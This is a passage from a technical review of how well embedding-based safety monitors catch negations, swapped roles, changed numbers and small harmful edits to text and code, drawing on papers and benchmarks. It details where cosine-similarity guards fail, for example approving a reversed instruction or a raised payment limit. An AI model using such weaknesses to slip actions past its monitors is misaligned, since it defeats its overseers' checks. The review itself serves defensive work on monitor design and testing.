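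Frias's tests separate the effect of wording from the effect of meaning. In naturally written examples, a reversed instruction had an average word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and a faithful restatement had about 0.06. The reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did in all 180 comparisons. When Frias matched the word overlap of reversals and restatements, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. In these matched tests, the two best encoders separated complete reversals from paraphrases with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90, while the production guard's encoder stayed near chance.

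These tests were small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap, but they suggest that good encoders do respond to negation. They respond even more to rewording, which a monitor can't control. Reversing an instruction may change only one word, far fewer than a faithful paraphrase that replaces nearly all of them.

General benchmarks are a poor guide to which encoders handle negation best. The ranking by Li and colleagues correlated at only 0.54 with the ranking on MTEB, the standard benchmark for embeddings, which covers tasks such as search, classification and clustering. Of the 29 encoders, the top one on MTEB came 19th in the foil test, and the top one in the foil test, sentence-t5-large, came 16th on MTEB.

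### How similar is a sentence to its negation?

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, started with sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, on a scale converted to run from 0 (different topics) to 1 (equivalent). Cao used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair, then checked whether general-purpose encoders placed the original sentence closer to its negation or to the second sentence.

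When people had rated the partner's similarity to the original sentence between 0 and 0.2, the negation was closer to the original than the partner was in 99% of cases. For partners rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in 52%. Even for partners rated above 0.8, or nearly equivalent, the partner was closer in only 77%. The encoders place a negated sentence about as close to the original as a sentence that people consider roughly equivalent. A threshold loose enough to accept ordinary paraphrases will therefore accept many negations too.

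Cao's remedy is a light adapter that gives each dimension of the embedding a weight and leaves the encoder unchanged. It learns the weights from examples that each contain a text T, a paraphrase P and a negation N. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so it is possible to calculate how much each dimension contributes to the difference cos(T, P) − cos(T, N). Let v̄ₖ be the average contribution of dimension k, divided by the largest average contribution. The weight is

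wₖ = e^(a·v̄ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(a·v̄ⱼ)

where a larger a makes the weights more uneven. The monitor multiplies each embedding by these weights before it computes the cosine.

Suppose an embedding has three dimensions, for topic, negation and wording, and

- T = (9, 1, 3)
- P = (9, 1, −3)
- N = (9, −1, 3)

The cosine is 0.80 between T and the paraphrase P, and 0.98 between T and the negation N, so the negation is closer to T. The three dimensions contribute to the difference between these cosines in the proportions 0, 2 and −18, which gives v̄ = (0, 1, −9). With a = 0.5, the weights are in the proportions 1, 1.65 and 0.01. The weighted cosines are 1.00 for the paraphrase and 0.94 for the negation, so the order is now correct. Most of the improvement comes from nearly removing the wording dimension. Real embeddings rarely have such clearly separated dimensions, and the gains are smaller.

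| Test, averaged over eight encoders | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a paraphrase over a simple negation | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| Correlation with human similarity ratings (out of 100) | 86.6 | 85.7 |
| Complex negation, weights from simple negations | 58.6% | 61.0% |
| Complex negation, weights from 200 examples of the same kind | 59.2% | 73.7% |

In the complex test, an encoder must pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates that combine negations with opposites, so guessing is right 33% of the time. An encoder that reacts only to the word "not" will fail, because "not open" can mean the same as "closed".

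The adapter takes little compute, and an operator can keep the original embedding for other tasks. But weights learned from simple negations improved results on the complex test by only 2.4 points, compared with 14.5 points for weights learned from examples that matched the test. An operator would therefore need examples of the kinds of negation found in the monitored texts.

### What retraining gains and costs

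Developers can also change the encoder. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) retrained all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used sentence encoder. They asked GPT-3.5 to write four negated and two hedged versions of each sentence. The negations used "not", words such as "nobody", prefixes such as "un-", and opposites, such as "is grounded" for "is flying", while the hedged versions added words such as "probably". After filtering, 31,000 sentences remained, and their variants gave 248,000 training triples. Training pulled each sentence towards its hedged versions and pushed it away from its negated versions, the hard negatives.

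The cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39 after retraining. The table shows the wider results, with higher scores being better on every scale.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four negation tests | 32.13 | 54.17 |
| NevIR (search with negation) | 8.10 | 40.56 |
| General search | 43.10 | 35.75 |
| Clustering | 43.69 | 36.88 |
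| Classification | 65.07 | 69.74 |
| Average of 56 general datasets | 58.79 | 57.14 |

Each NevIR test has two contrasting queries and two documents, one relevant to each query. An encoder passes only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so guessing gives 25%. The original encoder scores 8%, worse than guessing, because an encoder that ignores negation tends to rank the same document first for both queries and so gets only one right.

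The general average fell by less than two points, but the search score within it fell by more than seven. The search score is more relevant here because a codebook monitor in effect searches for known attacks. An operator who retrains an encoder to handle negation should check that it still finds reworded versions of the attacks in the codebook.

The hedged sentences helped limit the drop in search scores. In a comparison on fewer general datasets, the search score fell from 48.46 to 34.61 after training on the full data and to 30.88 after training on negations alone. Training on negations alone gave a slightly higher average on the negation tests, at 55.57.

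But training a safety monitor to treat hedged sentences as matches could also make it worse at detecting weakened rules. Changing "the agent must ask for approval" to "the agent should probably ask for approval" weakens a rule, and this training would move the embeddings of the two versions closer together. Frias found that the production guard was already worse at detecting a change from "must" to "should" than at detecting negation. Its AUC was 0.000 on one set of rewrites and 0.125 on another, compared with 0.433 and 0.442 for negation.

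### Is the fault in the embedding or the comparison?

Alshehri and colleagues argue that retraining often addresses the wrong part of the system. They studied CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space so that people can search for images using text. For many objects X, they subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X". The differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them. Ranking images by this direction alone distinguished images without the object from images with it, with an AUC of 0.70.

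CLIP's search results hardly reflected this information. CLIP ranked images for the query "no X" in almost the same order as for "a X", with a rank correlation of 0.94. For "no X", an image without the object scored higher than one with it only 11.2% of the time.

To explain why, Alshehri and colleagues split the query's embedding t into two parts. One part, t_s, is a combination of the embeddings of the objects that the query names. The remainder, t_r, is at right angles to those embeddings and includes the effect of "no". The score for an image with embedding v is then

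t·v = t_s·v + t_r·v

The t_s term is higher for images that contain the named object, and it varies enough between images to dominate the ranking. When the researchers multiplied t_r by larger and larger factors, the AUC for "no X" rose from 12% to about 66%. So the embedding contained information about the negation, but the dot product gave it too little weight. Amplifying t_r did not work for "neither A nor B", because there t_r favoured images that contained the objects.

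Five versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned, mostly to handle negation, still scored between 9.3% and 19.0% on "no X" queries. A simple rule outside the embedding reached 88.7%. It used the query "a X" to estimate the probability p that an image contains the object, then scored the image as 1 − p. To apply this rule, the system first has to recognise that the query contains a negation and what it applies to.

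*The Sound of Absence* reaches a different diagnosis for encoders that match text with audio. It concludes that the embedding space itself is at fault and that encoders need explicit training on negation. In its tests, changing "with no" to "with" moved the text embedding only 30% as far as replacing one of the sounds. The researchers tried to correct the queries by subtracting a fraction of the unwanted sound's embedding, but this raised the share of searches with the right recording in the top five by an average of only 1.2 points on one dataset and 1.7 on another. The two diagnoses are partly compatible, since a shift can be consistent enough to detect but too small for reliable search.

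These results apply only partly to text-only monitors. Two texts can both contain the word "not", whereas an image has no word to match the "not" in a query. If negation shifts text embeddings in a consistent direction, it raises the cosine similarity when both texts are negated and lowers it when only one is. If the shift is small, the similarity barely changes.

Cao's results are more direct evidence for text encoders. Reweighting the embeddings improved the handling of negation without changing the encoder, so the original embeddings must have contained information that plain cosine similarity used poorly. Cosine similarity is therefore at least part of the problem in text-only monitors too.

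The 1 − p rule is harder to transfer. A text monitor could remove "do not", compare the rest with its codebook and reverse the verdict. This would work for "Do not delete the backups", but "Do not forget to delete the backups" and "Do not leave any backups" are both harmful instructions. To handle them, the monitor has to work out what the "not" applies to.

### Language models misread negation too

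Using a model that reads the text, or reads both texts together, can help a great deal. Truong and colleagues gave the NevIR test to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and let it read each query alongside both documents. It scored 74%, compared with 41% for the retrained encoder. Fine-tuning it on the negated and hedged sentences raised this to 78% but lowered its score on a school mathematics test from 75% to 67%.

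Smaller models that read two texts together may not be reliable either. Frias replaced the cosine comparison with an entailment model, which had an AUC of 0.831 on the first set of rewrites but only 0.533, close to guessing, on a set written separately.

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) found related problems in 16 language models. Eight were from US companies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Four were Chinese, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, and four were small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Newer commercial models have since appeared, so the results may not apply to current ones.

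Each model had to agree or disagree with proposals about 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery, and the proposal was either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun counted agreement with the positive version and disagreement with the negative version as support for the act.

| Models | Support under "should" | Support under "should not" |
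|---|---|---|
| US commercial | 25% | 34% |
| Chinese | 37% | 21% |
| Small open models | 24% | 77% |

A consistent model would give similar figures in both columns, but the small models rejected both versions most of the time. Some dilemmas also had large changes that don't show in the averages. For the robbery, support among the US models rose from 40% to 98%.

These figures overstate how often the models favoured the act. People who read a sample of the answers found that 39 of the 102 counted as support did not support it, and 25 of those 39 opposed it overall. But a monitor that acts only on a guard model's yes-or-no verdict would still err when that verdict contradicts a sound explanation.

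Reasoning before answering may help models handle negation. Elkins and Chun measured the gap between each model's highest and lowest rate of support across four phrasings, two of which changed more than the negation. The gap was 47 percentage points for Grok 4.1 without reasoning and 20 with it. Making the models' outputs deterministic did not reduce the gap, so random variation between answers does not explain it.

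The audit measured models' opinions on dilemmas without clear answers. It did not test whether models obey prohibitions or classify harmful text correctly, so it is only indirect evidence about guard models. An operator can test a guard model directly with pairs such as "Delete the backups" and "Do not delete the backups", and with harmful instructions that contain "not".

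## Can it see who did what to whom?

"The client may withdraw money from the trustee's account" and "The trustee may withdraw money from the client's account" contain the same words but give different people access to different money. Reversing two roles may change only the order of the words, whereas negation usually adds a marker such as "not".

Much of what an agent does depends on roles, such as which account sends a payment and which receives it, or who gives an approval and who gets it. The order of steps matters too. Backing up a server and then wiping it is routine maintenance, but wiping it first destroys the data. If an encoder places an instruction and its reversal close together, a guard that compares the two will approve the reversal.

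The text may not show who is giving an instruction. "Send the customer list to this address" could be a user's legitimate request or a prompt injection on a web page the agent is reading. A monitor that embeds only this sentence gets the same embedding in both cases, however good the encoder is. The operator has to supply the source separately, for example by applying stricter rules to text from web pages. Adding a label such as "found on a web page" to the text would help less, because it changes only a few tokens.

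### How pooling can erase a role

An average does not depend on the order of its inputs. If every word had one fixed vector, "The tiger bites the snake" and "The snake bites the tiger" would have identical mean-pooled embeddings. A transformer gives "tiger" a different vector in each sentence, but averaging can still cancel the difference.

Suppose the first two numbers in a vector identify the animal and the third gives its role, with 1 for the biter and −1 for the bitten.

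| Sentence | Vector for "tiger" | Vector for "snake" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tiger bites the snake | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| The snake bites the tiger | (1, 0, −1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

A classifier can use the vector for "tiger" to detect whether the tiger was the biter. Averaging the sentence's word vectors loses this information unless some of their numbers depend on the combination of word and role, such as one that is high only when the tiger is the biter. Numbers that depend only on the role have the same average whichever animal bites, because every sentence has one biter and one bitten animal.

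Real token vectors do change slightly with a word's role. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the vectors of the same word in role-swapped pairs such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the language model Llama-3.2-3B, the median cosine distance was 0.11 in the early layers, 0.22 in the middle layers and 0.19 in the late ones. For words with two unrelated meanings, such as "bank", it was between 0.48 and 0.55. Some of the shift in the role-swapped pairs probably comes from the word's position, since this kind of model computes each token's vector only from that token and the ones before it.

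Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested 94 whole sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". They compared each with a passive version that kept the same roles ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a version that reversed them ("The author saved the lawyer"). In four language models, including BERT and Llama 2, the similarity between sentence vectors depended on grammatical structure and not on whether the roles matched. Human similarity ratings did reflect the roles. Averaging the token vectors instead of using one token's vector gave much the same result.

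Some attention heads in the models, the components that pass information between tokens, still reliably distinguished who acted from who was acted on. But Denning and colleagues found little evidence that any subset of the numbers in the sentence vectors encoded these roles. None of the four models had contrastive training, so the result applies only indirectly to sentence encoders.

CLIP, which does have contrastive training, retains slightly more. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tested its text encoder on 1,280 captions and their reversals, such as "cat on mat" and "mat on cat", and found a weak trace of the order in the embedding. That trace may partly reflect plausibility, because the original order was usually more likely. In a related test, the researchers changed the word for the spatial relation. The change scored 0.930 at that word's tokens, close to the maximum of 0.938,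 but only 0.070 in CLIP's single vector for the whole text.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It describes a model trained to reconstruct sentence embeddings from a list of each sentence's words and their roles. The reconstruction also worked for word-role combinations missing from the training data, such as "professor" as the subject. This suggests that sentence embeddings can represent roles in a regular way. However, a reconstruction can score well mainly by getting the words right, so the test does not show how far apart the embeddings of two role-reversed sentences are.

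### Examples from an encoder developer

Jina AI, which develops sentence encoders, has published several examples of the problem. One of its older encoders gave a cosine similarity of 0.9833 for "She ate dinner before watching the movie" and "She watched the movie before eating dinner". A newer one, jina-embeddings-v3, gave 0.9884 for "Flight from Berlin to Amsterdam" and the same flight in the opposite direction. The company chose these sentences to illustrate failures, so they do not show how often failures occur.

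Encoders that don't use mean pooling can also miss changes in word order. Jina AI scrambled "Berlin is the capital of Germany" into "the Germany Berlin is capital of". The cosine similarity between the two was 0.9295 for jina-embeddings-v3, which uses mean pooling, and 0.9304 for a BGE encoder that uses first-token pooling. Three BGE encoders, ranging from 33 million to 335 million parameters, differed only slightly in their sensitivity to word order. Jina AI suggests that encoders become less sensitive to sentence structure during contrastive training. This is plausible because training batches rarely contain two texts with the same words in different roles.

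The company then fine-tuned two encoders on about 11,000 examples, 10,000 of which involved negation. For the older Jina encoder, the cosine between the dinner sentences fell from 0.9833 to 0.9263. The cosine between "He is standing by the table" and "He is standing far from the table" fell much further, from 0.9116 to 0.4478. Training on more reversals might therefore help. But Jina AI did not publish the cosines between paraphrases after fine-tuning. If those fell by as much, a monitor would be no better at telling a reversal from a paraphrase.

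### A test in more than 275 languages

The largest test of failure rates is *ALEE* (Any-Language Evaluation of Embeddings; Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026), which extends the Sentence Smith method to translated texts. Each test case has an English original, an English foil and a human translation of the original. An encoder passes if it places the translation closer to the original than to the foil.

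Each foil contains one of four edits: a negation, a role swap, an antonym (a word's opposite) or a hypernym (a broader term). The researchers applied these edits to three collections of translated texts. One has 1,012 sentences in 200 languages, another 818 texts in 61 languages, and the third 854 sentences and 198 paragraphs in 275 languages. They tested 17 encoders, whose average triplet accuracies were as follows.

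| Edit | 200 languages | 61 languages | 275 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 83.7% | 84.1% | 76.8% |
| Antonym | 79.9% | 83.1% | 70.3% |
| Hypernym | 79.2% | 83.2% | 70.8% |
| Role swap | 78.6% | 80.7% | 71.1% |

Negation was the easiest edit in every collection, but the order of the other three varied. On average, the encoders failed on 19% to 29% of role swaps. Scores in the last column are lower mostly because it includes more rare languages, not because its texts are harder.

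Encoders differ widely, which the averages don't show. In the collection with 275 languages, EmbeddingGemma scored 80.7% on negation but 67.5% on role swaps, while BGE-M3 scored 82.8% and 76.7%. LaBSE did slightly better on role swaps than on negation in two collections, and an encoder from Nomic did so in all three. Operators should therefore test the encoder they plan to use.

### What if a reversed sentence makes no sense?

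Some role swaps produced nonsense. In one original, a team was looking for an effect caused by tidal forces between two bodies of dark matter. Its foil begins "The effects that the tide looks at". Michail and colleagues inspected 200 foils from each collection and judged at least 99% of them valid and at least 96% grammatical. They count strange foils as valid because the meaning has changed.

That is reasonable for checking that a foil differs from its original, but it makes the role-swap scores harder to interpret. In the dark-matter example, the foil also changes "forces" to "forcing" and adds "darken". An encoder could reject it because of these new words, or because the sentence is odd, without representing who did what, and its score would then be too high. Scores could also be too low if an encoder relies on which noun usually performs an action. It may place "The leaves eat the horse"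 close to the normal version and fail, although it might handle a more balanced pair correctly.

The first effect seems more likely to dominate when the wording changes this much, but the published scores do not separate plausible foils from strange ones. Most reversals that a monitor should catch are plausible. For example, either of two managers can authorise the other, and money can move in either direction between two accounts. Only the structure of such sentences shows who did what to whom, so an operator should build tests from pairs like these.

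### Longer texts, rarer languages and larger models

Each foil changed only one sentence, and accuracy fell as texts got longer. In the 61-language collection, accuracy was 9.4% lower for texts of several sentences than for single sentences, and 15.4% lower for paragraphs. In the 275-language collection, it fell by 16.0% from sentences to paragraphs. This fits the additive picture of embeddings, in which one changed part makes up less of a longer text.

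When Jina AI shuffled all the words in a text, the embedding changed more for longer texts. For its older encoder, the average cosine similarity with the original was 0.970 for texts of three tokens and 0.927 for texts of thirty. Shuffling a longer text moves many words a long way, whereas reversing a payment instruction in a long document moves only a few. An operator could embed each sentence separately, but a sentence such as "He approved it" doesn't identify the person or the thing approved.

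Encoders also did better in languages that are common in training data. Michail and colleagues measured the rank correlation between accuracy and the amount of text each language has in CC-100, a large collection of web text. It was 0.77 for the 200-language collection and 0.73 for the 275-language one. For one encoder whose developers had published its training languages, accuracy was more closely related to the contrastive fine-tuning data than to the earlier general training data.

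Accuracy was lower in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into more fragments, with rank correlations between −0.52 and −0.79. Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers, is an extreme case. Encoders typically scored 10% to 20% below their own averages on its six written varieties, and scores were lowest on the varieties whose words were split into the most fragments. Rare languages tend to have little training data and many fragments, so these correlations can't show which matters more.

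Using a larger model helped but did not solve the problem. The Qwen3 encoders, which Alibaba built from text-generating models, scored 69.1% with 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2% with 4 billion and 80.1% with 8 billion. LaBSE, which is smaller than all three, scored 87.9%. However, its developers trained it to match sentences with their translations, using hard negatives, and ALEE tests almost exactly that skill. Suitable training can therefore outweigh size, but these results don't show that small encoders handle roles better in general.

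### Why did Sentence Smith find negation harder?

Sentence Smith found the opposite, with encoders failing more often on negations (about 29%) than on role swaps (about 21%). Its role-swap figure is within ALEE's range, so the two tests, which differ in several ways, disagree mostly about negation.

| | Sentence Smith | ALEE |
|---|---|---|
| Reference text | English original | Translation of the original |
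| Correct match | English paraphrase | English original |
| Role swap | Exchanges two random concepts | Exchanges the one who acts and the one acted on |
| Foils kept | Only confident contradictions | All except those too close in meaning |
| Encoders | 29, many of them English-only | 17, nearly all multilingual |

The choice of reference text probably matters most. In Sentence Smith, the foil often shares more words with the reference than the correct paraphrase does, and Frias found the same imbalance between reversals and restatements. In ALEE, the reference is a translation, and neither English sentence shares many words with it. The foil has an extra "not" that matches nothing in the translation, whereas a clean role swap adds no such word.

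LaBSE ranked 16th of 29 encoders on Sentence Smith and second of 17 on ALEE. This suggests that test design affects the result a great deal, although the two tests also compared LaBSE with different encoders.

The definition of a role swap may matter too. Exchanging two random concepts can turn a noun into a verb and disrupt the whole sentence, which makes the foil easier to reject. The filters also differ. Li and colleagues kept only contradictions, which may have removed some of the subtler reversals. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" does not strictly contradict "The tiger bites the snake", because both can happen in the same fight.

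Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would give the same encoders the same foils, once with English paraphrases and once with translations. Until someone runs that test, Sentence Smith is the better guide for monitors that compare English texts with reworded English references, and ALEE is the better guide for monitors that compare texts across languages.

### Comparing sentences role by role

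Another way to handle roles is to identify them before comparing sentences. Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2025) tested this in *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning* on 2,800 sentence pairs, each rated for similarity by about 20 people. In 1,735 of the pairs, word overlap is misleading. Some have the same words in different roles, such as "The professor asked the student for help" and "The student asked the professor for help". Others keep the main event but add details, as when "The plane crashed in the desert" becomes a longer sentence about a cargo plane near an oasis at night.

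Their most successful method uses a parser to assign words to roles such as verb, agent (who acts) and patient (who is acted on). It averages fixed word vectors within each role, compares matching roles, and takes a weighted average of the results:

similarity = Σ βᵢ·simᵢ / Σ βᵢ

Here simᵢ is the cosine for role i. The weight βᵢ is 3 for the verb, 2 for each main participant and 0.5 for details such as time and place. The verbs in "The professor thanked the student" and its reversal match perfectly. If the vectors for "professor" and "student" have a cosine of 0.5, the similarity is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5) / 7, or 0.71. Averaging all the word vectors in each sentence would give a similarity of 1.

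The table shows how well several methods matched the human ratings, as rank correlations.

| Method | Other pairs | Pairs with misleading overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Average of fixed word vectors | 0.80 | −0.29 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI encoder | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| DefSent | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Matching of meaning graphs | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Role-by-role comparison | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The encoders were better on the other pairs but much worse when overlap was misleading. DefSent, an encoder trained to match words with their dictionary definitions, was a partial exception, which the researchers could not fully explain. Matching whole meaning graphs also did poorly, even though the graphs record roles. This suggests that the method of comparison matters as well as the information available.

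These correlations reflect more than sensitivity to roles, since an encoder could also have a lower correlation because it reacts too strongly to added details. But a separate breakdown showed that swapping words between roles lowered the encoders' similarity scores much less than it lowered human ratings.

Fine-tuning helped mainly when the training data included the same kinds of pairs as the test. Sentence-BERT's correlation on the misleading pairs rose from 0.17 to at least 0.8 after training on a random sample of the whole dataset, but only to 0.4 after training on the other pairs alone. An operator who fine-tunes an encoder on ordinary paraphrases should therefore not expect it to handle role reversals.

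The role-by-role method has practical limits. Fodor and colleagues used single-clause sentences, left out pronouns and explicit negation, and corrected some of the parser's output by hand. Real instructions are messier, and a parser that assigns the wrong roles would pass its mistakes on to the monitor.

Better agreement with human ratings may not be enough for a safety check, either. People rated sentences with two roles swapped as moderately similar, which makes sense when both describe the same kind of event. The example reversal above scored 0.71, so it would pass the production guard's threshold of 0.60. For a payment, it is safer to check that the sender and recipient exactly match the intended ones, which is easier when the agent records each in a separate field.

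## Can it see a small edit that makes text or code harmful?

Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a treatment plan can cause an overdose, and deleting a one-line length check can open a program to attack. Both edits leave nearly all the text unchanged. An encoder that averages token vectors gives such an edit little weight, and even less in longer texts.

### How averaging dilutes an edit

Suppose an encoder uses mean pooling, and an edit changes the vectors of k of a text's n tokens. Write hᵢ for a token's vector before the edit and hᵢ′ for the same token's vector after it. Subtracting one average from the other cancels the unchanged tokens and leaves

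e′ − e = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ′ − hᵢ)

where the sum covers the k changed tokens. If no vector moves by more than D, the sum has a length of at most kD, so

‖e′ − e‖ ≤ kD/n

If every token vector has length 1, D cannot exceed 2, the distance between two opposite vectors. Changing one token in 10 then moves the average by at most 0.2, and changing one in 500 moves it by at most 0.004.

The effect on the cosine also depends on the length of the average vector. If that length is 0.8, the sine of the angle between the original and edited embeddings is at most 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, for the short text and 0.005 for the long one. The cosine is therefore at least 0.968 for the short text and 0.99998 for the long one. By the carry-over bound, the edit to the long text could change a codebook score by at most about 0.005.

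This calculation ignores attention, through which changing one word also moves the vectors of the words around it. If each of the other n − k vectors moves by up to d, the bound becomes

‖e′ − e‖ ≤ (kD + (n − k)d)/n

With d = 0.05, the limit for one token in 500 rises from 0.004 to 0.054, and nearly all of it comes from tokens the edit did not change. A one-word edit in a long text can therefore noticeably change a mean-pooled embedding only if it moves many other token vectors in a similar direction, because shifts in random directions would mostly cancel. The limit does not apply to encoders that use the first or last token's vector, but they also have to fit the whole text into one fixed-size vector.

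### Changed numbers

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?" the correct answer is "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake", and the wrong answer changes 20% to 5%. An encoder passes if it gives the correct answer the higher cosine similarity to the question. The researchers developed the questions from real queries to financial databases, had a language model write the answers, and repeated the test with 17 other number formats.

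Average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56%, and smaller ones 51%. Accuracy varied a lot with the format of the number.

| Number format | Average of 13 encoders | Best encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal such as 0.8 | 61.6% | 74.2% |
| Percentage such as 8% | 59.7% | 69.9% |
| One digit | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| Two digits | 52.5% | 55.2% |
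| Three digits | 50.6% | 53.9% |
| Four digits | 50.0% | 52.3% |

With 1,000 questions, guessing would usually score between 47% and 53%, so even the best result for four-digit numbers is not clearly better than chance. One likely reason is that tokenizers split long numbers into fragments, so "1,100" may become "1", a comma and "100". Writing the numbers out as words helped slightly, but extra training on financial text gave no clear benefit.

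The encoders did much better on questions whose answer was a value above a threshold than on those whose answer was below it. An encoder that always placed the larger number closer to the question would get every "above" question right and every "below" question wrong, and score 50% overall. Some of the success on "above" questions may therefore come from a bias towards large numbers.

The surrounding words also weakened the signal. Deng and colleagues wrote a sentence about a shareholder's stake and filled in each number from 1 to 1,000. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, sentences with neighbouring numbers had cosines close to 1, while the bare numbers were further apart. Accuracy generally rose when they shortened a question about share prices to "Which number is above 200?" and its answers to "220" and "180". Both results fit the dilution argument.

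This task is harder than noticing that a number has changed, because the encoder has to place "20%" closer to "over 15%" than it places "5%". An encoder could fail at this and still give the two answers clearly different embeddings. Deng and colleagues tested whether the embeddings contain the numbers by using linear regression to predict each number from its sentence's embedding. They reported adjusted R² scores between 1.01 and 4.98, but a valid score cannot exceed 1. The formula is not valid when embeddings have more dimensions than there are test sentences, which was probably the case here, so these scores don't show whether the embeddings contain the numbers.

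If an operator stores a request about a lethal dose of a medicine in a codebook, a question about the normal dose will probably score almost as high. A guard that compares versions would probably approve a rewrite that raises a payment limit from $500 to $5,000. Ordinary software can catch that change by extracting every number with its unit, converting the units and comparing the values. The software must also match each number to the limit that applies to it, which depends on the surrounding text.

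### Matched safe and unsafe prompts

In many harmful requests, a single phrase separates them from harmless ones. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, paired 250 unsafe prompts with similar safe ones, using 25 pairs for each of ten types of difference. Most of the pairs came from XSTest, a test of whether chatbots wrongly refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. The researchers measured how close 11 encoders placed the two prompts in each pair, with the formula

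normalized similarity = (cosine − random cosine) / (1 − random cosine)

Here the random cosine is each encoder's average cosine similarity for randomly paired prompts, which ranged from 0.09 to 0.72 across encoders. Random pairs therefore average 0, and identical embeddings score 1. The table gives averages over all 11 encoders for three of the types.

| Difference | Safe prompt | Unsafe prompt | Normalized similarity |
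|---|---|---|---|
| Fact or justification | Why Hitler attacked Poland | Why Hitler was right to attack Poland | 0.64 |
| Game or real life | Stealing a car in GTA 4 | Stealing a car | 0.59 |
| Target | Gutting a fish | Gutting a human | 0.49 |

Scores were lower for words with two meanings (0.42) and for figurative language (0.36), as one would expect from contrastive training. The words around "kill" differ between a text about computer processes and one about murder, so training separates the two uses. But a question about stealing a car shares most of its vocabulary with the same question about a video game.

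Kim and colleagues also took 939 unsafe prompts and had GPT-4 turn each one into five safe prompts by changing a small part of it. The closest safe version of each prompt had an average similarity to the original of between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the encoder. In the Sentence-T5 family, the average fell from 0.68 for the smallest model (110 million parameters) to 0.60 for the largest (4.9 billion). SimCSE averaged 0.73 with training on contradictions and 0.68 without it, so this training did not help it separate safe prompts from unsafe ones.

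Some of GPT-4's edits were not small. "How can I cause the most pain to a human?" became "How can I support a friend who is in pain?", which changes most of the sentence. Closer matches would probably have scored higher.

The larger gap is that Kim and colleagues did not compare these scores with those of reworded unsafe prompts. If a reworded request for help with car theft also scores 0.59 against the original, no threshold can flag it and still allow the question about the game. A low score isn't always good either, because an encoder that is highly sensitive to any change of wording would also produce one. The results are therefore better evidence about which differences are hard to detect than about which encoder to choose. They also predate encoders such as EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding.

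### Vulnerable and patched code

Security patches provide examples of small edits with large consequences. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (Farhad and Dass, 2026) compared 3,789 functions that had known security flaws with their patched versions. The functions come from PrimeVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Five code models embedded them with mean pooling.

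| Model | Mean cosine | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.9988 | 0.9998 | 0.0036 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.9970 | 0.9995 | 0.0087 |
| CodeT5-770m | 0.9867 | 0.9979 | 0.0228 |
| CodeT5-base | 0.9834 | 0.9978 | 0.0396 |
| UniXcoder | 0.9767 | 0.9929 | 0.0442 |

The mean similarity of 0.9988 covers only matched pairs. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) points out that code models can also be anisotropic, which means that even unrelated functions can have very similar embeddings. Without a baseline from unrelated functions, the mean is weak evidence that the embeddings fail to distinguish patched code from the original.

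Averaging itself can raise the baseline. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, treat each token vector as the sum of a component that all tokens share and random noise. Averaging n tokens keeps the shared component and shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so longer texts end up closer to the shared direction and to each other. For two unrelated texts with m and n tokens, the expected cosine is about

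1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

where ρ is the squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of the shared component. Their simulation with random vectors corresponds to a ρ of about 41. The formula then gives 0.20 for two texts of 10 tokens and 0.92 for two texts of 500, although none of these "texts" has any content.

Real tokens are not random, and averaging also preserves a text's topic. But Mitra and Kumar found that length had a strong effect in four code language models. They compared versions of the same program in different languages, and measured how much closer the Python version was to the others than the others were to each other. Relative length alone explained between 52% and 75% of the variation in this difference. In CLIP, where contrastive training has reduced the shared component, length explained less than 1% under mean pooling. CodeBERT was trained mainly to fill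 in hidden words, so its embeddings of unrelated functions may well have a high cosine similarity.

The normalized similarity of a vulnerable function and its patch depends heavily on this missing number. Under the formula that Kim and colleagues used, it would be 0.998 if unrelated functions had an average cosine of 0.50 in CodeBERT, and 0.88 if they averaged 0.99. Detection also depends on how much harmless edits change the embedding. A monitor could still detect patches at a cosine of 0.9988 if renaming a variable left the cosine at 0.9999, but not if renaming lowered it to 0.995.

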